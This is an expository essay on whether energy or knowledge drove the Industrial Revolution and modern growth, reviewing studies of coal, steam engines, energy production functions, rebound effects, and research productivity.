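The Industrial Revolution is a better test, because people left records of prices, machines and the growth of towns. It also began the latest and fastest of Hanson's growth modes. Researchers still disagree about energy's role. Pezzey, Stern and Lu (2017) list many researchers who consider coal crucial and several who don't, and note that most growth economists leave energy out of their explanations.

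The historian E. A. Wrigley has made the best-known case for coal. He calls Britain before industrialisation an "organic economy", in which nearly all energy came from plants, and wind and water supplied the rest. Even making metal required woodland, because smelters heated the ore with charcoal. Wrigley estimated that making 10,000 tons of iron meant felling 100,000 acres of woodland (quoted in Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2014, *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*). A shortage of wood could therefore limit iron production even when people knew how useful iron was.

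Coal removed this restriction because it contains solar energy that plants had stored over millions of years. By 1800, English mines were producing as much energy as 11 million acres of woodland could have supplied, in a country of 32 million acres. Wrigley thinks that the Industrial Revolution could not have happened without this change, though coal alone was not enough to start it. He compares Britain with the Dutch, who also had the institutions that industry needed but depended on renewable energy, so their economy ran into limits that Britain escaped.

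The economic historian Robert Allen uses prices to explain when and where the Industrial Revolution began. Coal was unusually cheap in Britain and labour unusually expensive, so an employer there could save money by replacing workers with a machine that wasted fuel. The same machine would have lost money in China or the Netherlands. In this explanation, energy matters mainly because its price made certain inventions worth developing.

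Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, gives the leading role to "useful knowledge", meaning an understanding of how nature behaves and the techniques based on it. Many earlier inventions had led nowhere because people didn't know enough about why they worked to improve them. By the eighteenth century, craftsmen and natural philosophers were exchanging what they knew, and improvements appeared in many trades at once, including some that used little coal. Mokyr calls scarcity "a steering mechanism, not a primum movens" (first cause) of technology. He thinks that without coal, inventors would have worked on replacing it, perhaps with water power, peat or wood.

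In Ireland, one of his examples, coal cost two to two and a half times as much as in Britain, but outside metalworking, fuel made up at most 4% of an industry's costs. Expensive coal therefore raised Irish costs by no more than 10%. Lower wages should have more than made up the difference, so something other than fuel must have held Irish industry back.

### What would the loss of coal have cost?

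Clark and Jacks (2004), in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, asked whether better technology caused the growth of coal mining. They studied more than 200 leases from the coalfields of north-east England. If landowners had expected coal to become much harder to extract, those with shallow seams would have waited for higher prices or demanded high rents. Clark and Jacks calculate that rents in the 1740s would then have been about 42% of the price of coal at Newcastle, roughly ten times what landowners charged. They conclude that miners could have dug far more coal at any time before 1760 if there had been buyers for it. Mining productivity rose only about 10% in total between the 1760s and the 1860s, while productivity in cotton rose by 3.1% a year.

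This is evidence against the idea that better mining released the coal. It's less conclusive about steam, because miners had been using steam pumps for a generation by the 1740s. The low rents may partly reflect the confidence those pumps gave landowners.

Clark and Jacks then imagined England without its own coal. If every ton had come by sea, at the cost of shipping it from Newcastle to London, the extra cost would have been about 3.9% of GDP. With no coal anywhere in Europe, households could have burned Baltic wood, at an extra cost of about 2% of GDP in the 1860s. Industry would have added at least another 4% if it had kept using as much energy. (Fernihough and O'Rourke report that the version published in 2007 put the total at no more than 4%.) By comparison, Clark and Jacks estimate that output per person would have been at least 23% lower without the advances in textiles.

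Replacing coal with wood looks harder than those percentages suggest because of the land it would have required. By Clark and Jacks's figures, replacing just the coal that English households burned in the 1860s would have taken 25 million acres of forest, nearly all of England's farmland. Households burned about 35% of the total, so replacing all the coal would have taken over 70 million acres, more than twice the area of England. The estimate of a small loss therefore depends on foreign forests supplying the wood without a steep rise in price. Clark and Jacks accept that the price would probably have risen, and call their conclusion about industry "no more than an interesting suggestion".

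There is also a problem with judging coal by its share of costs. British cotton mills in the years around 1880 burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton, and coal was still a minor expense because it was so cheap. When energy and other inputs are hard to exchange for one another, a cheap input can take up a small part of the budget and still do great damage if most of it disappears. (The same difficulty arises in measuring how much energy matters to modern economies.)

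### Cities near coalfields

Fernihough and O'Rourke studied where people actually moved, rather than imaginary economies. They collected the populations of 2,147 European cities between 1300 and 1900 and measured each city's distance to the nearest of 124 coalfields. They compared cities near coal with cities farther away, before and after the arrival of coke smelting and steam engines, allowing for differences between countries and for features such as coasts, rivers and soils that suited potatoes. Because miners might have opened pits near cities that were already growing, Fernihough and O'Rourke also used each city's distance to rocks from the Carboniferous period, which often contain coal and formed long before the cities existed.

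Being near coal made no difference to a city's growth before 1750. After that, cities near coalfields grew faster, though the effect appeared later on the Continent than in Britain. Fernihough and O'Rourke declare Wrigley right, "and spectacularly so". They attribute about 60% of European urban growth between 1750 and 1900 to the new technologies that used coal.

The change after 1750 is more convincing than the 60% estimate. Fernihough and O'Rourke estimated how large cities would have been without coal technology by subtracting an effect that shrinks with distance from a coalfield and reaches zero only at 10,000 kilometres. That cutoff comes from the way they scaled their distances, and a shorter one would have given a smaller percentage. Some cities near coal probably also grew by attracting workers and factories that would otherwise have gone elsewhere in Europe. The abstract of the published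 article, Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021), reports the change after 1750 but not the percentage.

The timing supports both sides. The coal had been in the ground for about 300 million years, and people had been burning it since the Middle Ages. But it only began to determine which cities grew when people learned to smelt iron with it and turn its heat into motion. After that, cities without coal nearby could not benefit equally from that knowledge.

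### Two centuries in Sweden

*The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth* (Stern and Kander, 2011) provides the most direct comparison of energy and knowledge for a whole economy. It uses Sweden's unusually long records, which include estimates of firewood, food and fodder. The energy Sweden used was worth about 90% as much as its GDP in 1800, but just above 10% in 2000.

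Their model has the same form as the two-input formula for knowledge and energy:

Y = [a·V^ρ + b·(A·E)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, and a and b are weights. V combines labour, machines and the technology that makes labour more productive. E is the supply of energy, adjusted for quality because a unit of electricity can do more than a unit of heat from firewood. A measures how much people get out of each unit of energy. Multiplying A by E gives "effective energy", so halving the wood a stove needs has the same effect as doubling the supply of wood.

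Stern and Kander estimated the elasticity of substitution at 0.64 to 0.69. A value below 1 means that an economy with a fixed supply of effective energy eventually stops growing. It also explains why energy's share of costs fell as effective energy grew faster than the rest of the economy and became cheap.

They then ran the model for 1800 to 2000 several times, each time preventing one thing from improving.

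| What did not improve | GDP per person in 2000, as a share of the full model |
|---|---|
| Energy quality | 79% |
| Quantity of energy | 42% |
| Technology that augments labour | 28% |
| Technology that augments energy | 24% |

In a simulation that held the quantity of energy, its quality and the technology for using it constant, GDP per person fell to a third of its 1800 level. Population roughly quadrupled over the period, so four people had to share the effective energy that had once served one.

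Stern and Kander present this as evidence of energy's importance, and it is, for effective energy as a whole. But if we count getting more from the same fuel as knowledge, the two largest losses in the table both come from missing knowledge. Extra fuel mattered less, though its absence still cuts GDP per person by more than half. Sweden's economy was short of energy, and better ways of using energy did more to relieve the shortage than extra fuel did.

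Technology for using energy was especially important in the nineteenth century, when stoves, engines and iron smelting improved quickly. Labour-augmenting technology became the main source of growth in the second half of the twentieth century. Kander and Stern's later study, *Economic growth and the transition from traditional to modern energy in Sweden*, also found that labour-augmenting technology increasingly became the most important single driver of growth after 1890.

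The model behind these experiments takes technology, population and saving as given, although all of them would have responded to a shortage of energy. It also has labour-augmenting technology getting worse before 1900, which suggests that it doesn't divide the credit between the inputs very accurately. Stern and Kander admit it is hard to rule out that energy's share of costs fell because a traditional, energy-intensive part of the economy gave way to a modern one. In that case, σ could be 1 and energy a weaker constraint.

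### The steam engine

The steam engine shows how energy and knowledge affected each other. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The cold water also chilled the cylinder, so most of the next charge of steam went into reheating the metal. Only about half a per cent of the energy in the coal became useful work.

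This hardly mattered at a coal mine, where the fuel was on the spot and the engine could burn small pieces that were difficult to sell. But it mattered a great deal where coal had to be shipped in. Clark and Jacks estimate that in the 1740s, shipping and taxes added 17 shillings to the price of a ton of Newcastle coal in London, where it sold for about 23 shillings. Coal to run the same engine therefore cost almost four times as much in London as in Newcastle.

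Engineers reduced the waste step by step. John Smeaton roughly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's design by testing and adjusting its parts. James Watt, whose engines were in commercial use by 1776, condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. Engineers in Cornwall, which mined tin and copper but had to bring in all its coal by sea, later used steam at higher pressure and let it expand in the cylinder.

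| Engine | Share of the coal's energy turned into work | Coal per kilowatt-hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen, 1710s | About 0.5% | 26 kg |
| Smeaton, 1770s | About 1% | 13 kg |
| Watt, late 1770s | About 2.5% | 5 kg |
| Good Cornish engine, 1840s | About 10% | 1.3 kg |
| Modern coal power station | About 40% | 0.3 kg |

The efficiencies are approximate because early engineers measured how much water an engine could raise with a bushel of coal. The last column is calculated from these efficiencies and the energy content of coal that Clark and Jacks assume.

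By these figures, a Watt engine in London would have cost less to fuel than a Newcomen engine in Newcastle, so better design made up for London's more expensive coal. In Allen's explanation of how the Industrial Revolution spread, cheap coal made inefficient engines worth building in one place, the people who built and ran them learned to improve them, and the improved engines were worth using where coal was expensive.

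Steam came too late and spread too slowly to have started the process by itself. According to an estimate in Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, engines used only a tenth of England's coal in 1800, and most of the early demand was for heat. Steam supplied 35,000 of Britain's 170,000 horsepower in 1800 and 2,060,000 of its 2,300,000 in 1870. Even if engines in 1870 had needed only a quarter as much coal for the same work, they would have burned about fifteen times as much in total. Greater efficiency made steam worth using for many more things, so Britain still needed more energy.

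Neither energy nor knowledge would have been enough alone. More coal in 1700 would have meant warmer houses and cheaper salt and bricks, but it could not have driven a cotton mill until somebody knew how to get steady rotation from a fire. A drawing of Newcomen's engine would have been little use where fuel cost more than the labour it saved. The knowledge didn't have to be scientific theory. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824, more than a century after Newcomen's pump, and he developed it by thinking about existing engines.

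Knowledge also gradually made ironworks less dependent on nearby coal. Early ironworks had to be close to coalfields because they burned so much coal. By about 1890, blast furnaces needed so much less coke that carrying coke to the iron ore in Lorraine had become cheaper than carrying the ore to the Ruhr coalfields.

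## How much does modern growth depend on energy?

In the industrial countries of the late twentieth century, labour made up about 70% of the cost of all inputs, capital 25% and energy 5% (Kümmel and Lindenberger, 2014, *How energy conversion drives economic growth far from the equilibrium*). Most economists infer that energy has a correspondingly small effect on output. Some physicists and ecological economists, who study the economy as part of the natural world, think the effect is up to ten times larger.

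### Why a small bill suggests a small effect

Consider a firm that buys energy at a fixed price. If one more dollar of energy would add two dollars to its output, the firm gains by buying more, and it keeps buying until the last dollar of energy adds just one dollar of output. If Y is the value of output, E the quantity of energy and p its price, the firm stops when

∂Y/∂E = p

Multiplying both sides by E/Y gives

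(∂Y/∂E)·(E/Y) = pE/Y

The left side is the output elasticity of energy. The right side is energy spending as a share of the value of output, which is also energy's share of total cost if input costs add up to the value of output. If this share is 5%, losing 10% of the energy lowers output by about 0.5%.

The argument assumes that firms take prices as given, minimise their costs and can vary each input freely, and that returns to scale are constant, so doubling every input doubles output. It holds only for small changes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that even when firms don't fully minimise costs, the shares reflect what they believe an extra unit of each input is worth.

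In a competitive economy, if oil producers become 1% less efficient, total output falls by 1% times the ratio of oil sales to GDP, as Baqaee (2025) explains in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*. The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that this rule holds for supply chains of any complexity. A common objection is that energy goes into everything. Ayres and Warr (2002) argue in *Accounting for Growth* that every later stage of production multiplies energy's contribution, so its real weight far exceeds its share of income. But the sales figure already includes those later stages. Monopoly power, taxes and financial frictions can break the rule.

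### Kümmel's larger estimates

Energy use fell by up to 7% in the oil crisis of 1973–75. If energy's effect on output matched its 5% share of costs, output should have fallen by at most 0.35%, but Kümmel and Lindenberger point out that it fell by up to ten times as much. They reject the assumption that firms can combine inputs as they like. A machine can't use more energy than it was designed for, and the technology of the time limits how many tasks a firm can automate. If these limits prevent firms from replacing expensive workers with cheap energy, an extra unit of energy can be worth much more than it costs.

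The physicist Reiner Kümmel devised a production function, called LinEx, that allows for such limits:

Y = Y₀·E·exp[a(2 − (L + E)/K) + ac(L/E − 1)]

K, L and E are capital, labour and energy relative to a base year. The number a describes how efficient the capital is, and c describes how much energy it needs when fully used. Energy's elasticity is then

γ = 1 − aE/K − acL/E

Kümmel and Lindenberger choose a and c to match the history of output and ignore cost shares. Their average elasticities are below.

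| Economy | Capital | Labour | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1960–2000 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| German industry, 1960–1999 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Japanese industries, 1965–1992 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| United States, 1960–1996 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

By these estimates, 10% less energy would lower output by about 3.5% in the United States and 7% in Japan. 10% more labour would raise output by only about 1%, even though workers received around 70% of all payments. The margin of error on the American labour estimate is as large as the estimate itself.

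The fitted curves follow actual output very closely and leave almost no growth unexplained, partly because Kümmel and Lindenberger let a and c change over time. For Germany, they use five coefficients to describe these changes, including a sharp break at reunification in 1990. They attribute the changes to human creativity and estimate that it contributes about as much as labour, but the margins of error are larger than the estimates. So the model still includes some of what other economists call technological progress, in the form of changes in a and c.

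### Energy after conversion losses

Robert Solow found that growth in capital and labour left more than 85% of American economic growth between 1909 and 1949 unexplained. Economists call this part the Solow residual and usually attribute it to technological progress.

Ayres and Warr tried to explain the residual by measuring energy differently. They started from exergy, the maximum work that an energy source could do in its surroundings. Engines, furnaces and power stations waste much of it. The rest becomes useful work, such as the motion of a car's wheels or the heat that reaches a factory process. They estimated useful work in the United States from 1900 to 1998, including that of horses and mules, which turned only about 4% of the energy in their feed into work.

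With raw fuel as the third input, no version of Ayres and Warr's model could reproduce American growth, because output had grown faster than capital, labour and energy, and under constant returns it can't grow faster than all its inputs. Useful work had grown much faster than fuel use because conversion had become more efficient. Replacing fuel with useful work in the LinEx function cut the average squared error from 22.9 to 3.6, and including work by animals cut it to 0.9. Almost all growth until the mid-1970s was then explained. About 12% of later growth was not, and Ayres and Warr suspect that information technology was responsible. Kümmel and Lindenberger describe Ayres and Warr's elasticities as similar to their own.

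But useful work is raw energy multiplied by efficiency, much like the "effective energy" in Stern and Kander's model of Sweden. The main result of Ayres and Warr's *Accounting for growth* (2005) is that useful work explains growth and raw energy does not. As with the Swedish results, this is at least as much evidence for knowledge as for energy. Ayres and Warr found a physical measure for a large part of technological progress, but they did not show that more fuel would have produced the same growth.

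### Quantities that rise together

Output, capital, energy and useful work all grew for most of the century, and a model can fit one rising series to another even when neither causes the other. In a note, Ayres and Warr describe researchers who fitted American output from 1929 to 1969 to capital and energy, and got an elasticity of 0.98 for energy and 0.03 for capital. Replacing energy with electricity gave 0.99 for capital and almost nothing for electricity. A third version used only capital and labour, with no energy or technological progress. All three accounted for more than 99% of the variation in output. Ayres and Warr concede that nobody can find the best production function from such statistics.

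Santos, Domingos and colleagues (2016) point out in *Does a small cost share reflect a negligible role for energy* that Ayres and Warr adjusted energy, but not labour or capital, for quality. They may therefore have attributed to useful work some growth that came from better-educated workers and better machines. Santos and colleagues also report a more basic criticism, that production functions for a whole economy may fit well only because national accounts define output as the sum of payments to capital and labour. That would undermine the standard models too. Heun, Santos and Brockway (2017), in *From theory to econometrics to energy policy*, warn that early modelling choices can lead to very different conclusions.

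One way to deal with common trends is to test for cointegration, which checks whether several drifting series keep a stable relationship or just happen to drift the same way. Santos and colleagues did this for Portugal from 1960 to 2009. In their best models, capital and labour produced output with elasticities that matched their cost shares, and useful work determined the amount of capital. Energy could then matter a great deal without contradicting the cost shares, because it would affect output through the machines it runs. The study covers only one country over fifty years, though, and a stable relationship between machines and energy could also mean that people who buy machines then buy the energy to run them.

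Causation may well run from output to energy, since richer people heat larger houses and drive more. Many economists have investigated the direction with Granger tests, which check whether past energy use helps to predict output better than past output alone, and vice versa. Bruns, Gross and Stern (2014), in *Is There Really Granger Causality between Energy Use and Output?*, combined the results of this very large literature and found no genuine causal effect in it as a whole. When researchers controlled for energy prices, they did find a robust effect of output on energy use. Bruns and Stern (2015) attribute the excess of positive findings to overfitting, in which a model has too many terms for a short series and so fits noise.

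These tests don't rule out a small effect of energy, because an elasticity of 0.05 would be hard to detect in a few decades of data. Ayres and Warr also cite tests by David Stern in which energy appeared to drive growth once he adjusted for the quality of different fuels. Still, the statistical evidence gives little support to elasticities of 0.35 or more.

### When a small share misleads

The cost-share rule describes small changes from the economy's current state. For large changes, the effect also depends on how easily other inputs can replace energy. The table uses the standard two-input formula, with energy starting at 5% of costs and everything else held fixed.

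| Fall in energy supply | Output lost at σ = 1 | Output lost at σ = 0.5 | Output lost at σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 3% | 5% | 13% |
| 90% | 11% | 31% | 79% |

If the energy supply falls by 10%, the difficulty of substituting other inputs hardly affects how much output is lost. But if substitution is difficult, a 90% cut can eliminate most of the economy's output, even if energy previously made up only a twentieth of spending. Similarly, a data centre's electricity may cost much less than its chips, but the chips can't run without it.

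A rising cost share is the warning sign. At σ = 0.2, halving the energy supply raises energy's share from 5% to 46%, because buyers compete for an input they can't easily replace. Baqaee reports a milder rise in the 1970s, with world oil sales going from 2% of GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, so a further loss of oil would have done four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, calculate that allowing for such changes in share almost triples the estimated effect of the oil shocks on world output.

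This correction explains only part of Kümmel and Lindenberger's puzzle. Tripling the predicted loss of 0.35% gives about 1%, which is still far less than the worst falls in output. Some of the recession probably had other causes, and a recession reduces energy use, so reduced supply did not cause all of the 7% drop in energy use. The oil shocks therefore show that energy's elasticity can rise quickly in a shortage, but not that it was 0.35 or higher in ordinary years.

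*The role of energy in economic growth* argues that economists designed mainstream growth models mostly to explain the last sixty years, when developed countries had cheap and abundant energy. A model that works under those conditions may fail if growth becomes fast enough to make energy scarce again.

### Can capital and knowledge replace resources?

The oil shocks also revived an older dispute. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971) that production always turns useful energy and materials into waste. Workers and machines carry out this transformation but do not become part of the product, so adding more of them can't make up for missing materials. Ayres and Warr, inspired by this work, mock an economics textbook in which bakeries make bread from capital and labour, without flour or fuel.

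Solow and Joseph Stiglitz took a more optimistic view in separate papers of 1974. Both did include a finite resource, in an equation of this form:

Y = A·K^α·L^β·R^γ

R is the amount of the resource in use. Solow showed that if α is larger than γ, a constant population can maintain its consumption forever, even without new technology, by building up capital as the resource dwindles. Stiglitz showed that technological progress can also offset the resource's decline.

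With the cost shares as exponents (0.25 for capital, 0.70 for labour and 0.05 for energy), 15% more capital makes up for halving the energy supply, and another 15% makes up for halving it again. Knowledge (A) has an even larger effect. If it rises by 1% a year, output can stay level while energy use falls by 18% a year. After fifty years, the economy would produce as much as before with about one 21,000th of the energy.

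Few people would believe that last number, which follows from using an equation where σ is always 1. At σ = 0.5, capital and labour can still make up for a halving of energy, but no amount of them can maintain output once energy falls to a twentieth of its original level. At σ = 0.65, close to the Swedish estimate, this floor is about 1/260 of the original level. Georgescu-Roegen was right that a floor exists, since heating a kettle or smelting iron takes a minimum amount of energy. But for many purposes the floor may be far below present use, and better designs can bring an economy closer to it. People can also switch to things that take less energy to make.

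Both sides assumed that nature supplies a fixed amount of the resource. In *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, Lemoine (2025) studies economies that must produce their energy and finds that growth depends on the source. Biomass slows growth in output per person because it needs land. Without new technology, coal can keep output per person steady but can't raise it. Only a manufactured source, such as solar panels, can drive long-run growth by itself. This requires panels that yield much more energy than it takes to make them, and either factories that can replace labour with energy or robots that build both the panels and more robots. Energy still limits such an economy, but growth can raise that limit.

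### Does past wealth need a fixed amount of power?

The atmospheric scientist Tim Garrett thinks that the link between energy and the economy is much tighter than any of these models allow. He compares energy use with all the output that people have ever produced, not with one year's output. Garrett, Grasselli and Keen (2020), in *Past production constrains current energy demands*, write the relationship as

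E = λW

E is the world's rate of energy use, and W is the sum of all past output, adjusted for inflation. From 1980 to 2017, their ratio, λ = E/W, stayed close to 5.9 watts per thousand dollars (at 2010 prices), varying by only about 2%. Garrett and colleagues explain this by comparing civilisation to a growing child, in that both use most of their energy to maintain what they have already built and a small surplus to grow.

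Each year's output Y is what gets added to W, so energy use rises by λY a year. Dividing by E gives

growth rate of energy use = λ·(Y/E)

Y/E is output per unit of energy, the usual measure of efficiency. In Garrett's theory, a more efficient economy grows faster, and so does its energy use. Garrett and colleagues name past efficiency gains as the primary driver of growth. So even in this theory, knowledge determines how fast the economy grows, although its size remains inseparable from its energy use.

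There are good reasons to doubt that λ is a law of nature. W never shrinks, so a meal eaten in the year 1000 counts forever, just like a bridge that still stands. Garrett and colleagues acknowledge that the meal is gone, but reply that the formula still works if a steady fraction of output goes into expansion. They also had to estimate the value of everything produced before the year 1. Doubling their estimate would lower λ to 5.2, and halving it would raise λ to 6.2. Even with their preferred estimate, λ fell from 6.04 in the 1980s to 5.79 after 2010.

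The close fit is also weaker evidence than it appears. A running total changes slowly, and world energy use grew fairly smoothly over the same years. If two such quantities grow at around 2% a year, their ratio will stay nearly constant for decades whether or not one depends on the other. The relationship also can't hold year by year. World energy use fell in 2020, so the formula would imply that world output was negative that year.

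### Less energy per dollar, more energy in total

Economists who disagree with Garrett often point to decoupling, the tendency of output to grow faster than energy use. Decoupling is relative when energy use per unit of output falls, and absolute when total energy use falls while output grows.

The world's energy use is still growing, but more slowly than its economy. According to the International Energy Agency, the world economy grew by 3.2% in 2024 and energy demand by 2.2%, so energy use per unit of output fell by about 1%. Some rich countries have grown without using more energy. The United States uses about as much energy as it did in 2000 and produces over 50% more, although it also imports goods that other countries used energy to make.

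People want to know whether they can produce more next year without using more energy, and comparing energy use with GDP is the right way to answer that. The American record shows that one large economy can do it for more than twenty years. Garrett (2018), in *Will growth transition to collapse?*, calls the comparison "deeply misleading" because GDP covers a single year, while energy sustains everything built over centuries.

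If energy per unit of output falls by 1% a year, it takes about seventy years to halve. An economy that doubled every year, as some people imagine for the Singularity, would have to halve that ratio every year to keep energy use level. We can therefore infer little from present decoupling about whether such growth could avoid an energy limit.

### The rebound effect

Decoupling is slow partly because people respond to greater efficiency by consuming more. A car that needs less fuel is cheaper to drive, so its owner drives more. The owner may also spend the savings on a flight, and if more people buy cars, factories need more steel. Economists call this the rebound effect and measure it as the share of the expected energy savings that doesn't occur. If a 5% gain in efficiency reduces energy use by only 2.5%, the rebound is 50%. If the rebound exceeds 100%, greater efficiency raises total energy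 use, as it probably did with Britain's steam engines.

Whether greater efficiency reduces energy use depends on how much demand grows in response. Suppose that doubling efficiency halves the cost of light. If people then use 50% more light, energy use falls by a quarter, but if they use three times as much, it rises by half. American power stations cut the fuel they needed per kilowatt-hour to a ninth during the twentieth century, while electricity production rose several hundredfold. Population and income growth contributed to this rise, as did the many new uses that cheap electricity made worthwhile.

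Estimates of the rebound for whole economies vary widely. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, puts the American rebound at close to 100%, with the savings gone within about three years. Among the earlier studies Santetti reviews, a simulation of the United Kingdom gave 30% in the short run and 50% in the long run. Another study found 13% for the United States and the United Kingdom and over 100% for China. A study of 55 countries found a negative long-run rebound, meaning energy use fell by more than expected.

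Santetti's figure may be too high because the method treats unexpected falls in energy use as gains in efficiency if economic activity and energy prices do not explain them, and then tracks energy use afterwards. A mild winter would also cause an unexplained fall and then a return to normal, which would look like a complete rebound. The weakness of the simulations is that their results depend heavily on the elasticities their builders choose.

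Rebound undermines efforts to save energy, but output can still grow. If a better design lets people do twice as much with each unit of energy and they keep using the same total, knowledge has doubled output without any extra energy. Energy becomes a limit again when people want more than that.

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to an economy with nearly perfect technology. Shortages of particular materials would largely become a need for more energy, which people could use to recover scattered minerals or make substitutes. GDP could in principle keep rising without more energy or materials, for example through online services. But if firms competed to grow with few legal restraints, Pueyo expects that extreme efficiency could bring an equally extreme rebound in resource use. Even then, machines might keep becoming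 more capable. Similarly, when an ecosystem reaches its resource limits, its total production often stops growing, while species that process more information gradually replace the earlier ones.

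## Are new ideas getting harder to find?

A litre of petrol can power only one car at a time, but the design of a better engine can go into every car in the world. Economists call petrol a rival good, because one person's use of it rules out anyone else's, and they call the design nonrival. Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this difference in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990).

Romer gives the example of a firm that makes hard disks. Its engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive. With one factory and 100 workers, the firm then makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer mistakenly writes trillions.) To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. If the engineers had instead spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would make 6 million megabytes a year.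 Doubling every input, including design time, would therefore triple output.

If A stands for ideas, X for all the rival inputs (energy, workers and machines) and F for output, then

F(A, 2X) = 2·F(A, X)

F(2A, 2X) > 2·F(A, X)

Economists call the second result increasing returns to scale. It makes ideas an exception to the rule that an input's share of costs shows its effect on output. In a competitive economy, paying labour, capital and energy for what they add uses up all the revenue and leaves nothing for inventors. Romer concluded that inventors must be able to charge more than their production costs, for example by holding a patent.

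If twice as many people share the same supply of energy, each gets half as much, but they can all use the same idea in full. In *Paul Romer*, the economist Charles Jones (2019) gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and sugar that saves children from dying of diarrhoea. Treating one more child uses up some sugar, but the recipe remains as useful as before. Income per person can therefore grow with the total stock of ideas, even if the stock per person does not grow.

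### From research to growth

Nonrivalry makes an idea valuable once somebody has found it, but the next one may take much more work. Growth economists describe the search with an idea production function:

A' = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, A' is how much it rises each year, R is research effort and δ (delta) is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. At λ = 0.75, they make only 68% more, because some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

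A'/A = δ·R^λ·A^(−β)

If β is zero, A disappears from the right side, and a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing exponentially forever. Romer assumed that β is zero, and so did Kremer in his model of population and invention. If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth.

For growth to stay steady, R^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β. If research effort grows at the rate n and technology at the rate g, this means λn = βg, so

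g = λn/β

With λ = 1, β = 3.1 and research effort growing by 4% a year, technology grows by about 1.3% a year. Because β is 3.1, each time technology doubles, it takes 8.6 times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate. If research effort stopped growing, the growth rate of technology would halve in about 25 years and fall to a fifth of its initial value in a century.

The constant δ doesn't appear in the result, so a better scientific method that made every researcher twice as productive would speed up progress only for a while. Technology would end up at a higher level, but growth would eventually return to its old rate. The equation sets no upper limit on technology, which keeps rising as long as anyone does research. A finite stock of discoverable facts would add a limit.

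The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. Here it is 0.32, so doubling all the research ever done raises technology by only 25%. (Researchers have since estimated the same ratio for AI software.)

### Eighteen times as many researchers

The figure of 3.1 comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the best-known attempt to measure how quickly research gets harder. They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They mostly estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. Spending on laboratory equipment and electricity therefore counts as the researchers the same money could have hired, so "research effort" already includes physical inputs.

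Computer chips are the study's most famous case. The number of transistors on a chip rose by a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining that growth took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a 2025 essay in Asterisk, disputes the study's conclusion but summarises its other main results. Yields of the major American crops grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them increased between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the economy, research effort has increased twentyfold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth has slowed.

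For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted the new drugs that American regulators approved each year. According to their *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019), research effort rose ninefold after 1970. Approvals per researcher fell to an eleventh of their 1970 level by 2007, then recovered to a fifth by 2014. Bloom and colleagues also studied cancer and heart disease, measuring research by scientific publications and results by years of life saved.

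The appendix includes more cautious estimates, in which researchers' wages rise 1% a year faster than in the main results. This reduces the estimated growth in the number of researchers and lowers β for the whole economy from 3.1 to 2.5.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 |
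| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −5.2% to −8.9% | 3.8 to 6.4 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −2.3% to −5.1% | 2.6 to 5.7 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +2.3% to −2.4% | −1.7 to 1.8 |

The ranges for crops come from two measures of research spending. By one of them, cotton research became more productive, so the decline is not quite universal.

Chips have one of the fastest falls in research productivity but the lowest positive β, because β is the rate of that fall divided by the rate at which the technology improved. Research productivity for chips fell by about 6% a year while the chips improved by 35% a year, which gives a β of about 0.2. So if λ is 1, doubling the total research ever done on chips would double the number of transistors on a chip about five times, whereas doubling the total research ever done in the economy would less than double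 productivity.

These numbers depend on the unit of measurement. A chip with twice as many transistors doesn't make its owner twice as productive, so measuring progress by economic value would give chips a higher β. For a self-improving technology, the relevant measure is how much research the improved technology can do.

### What counts as an idea?

The critics mostly accept that research effort grew much faster than its results, but they disagree about what this means. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show how much the measured change in research productivity depends on the definition of an idea. Productivity fell by a factor of 18 if an idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold over the same years if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Bloom and colleagues chose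 the percentage definition and wrote that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper.

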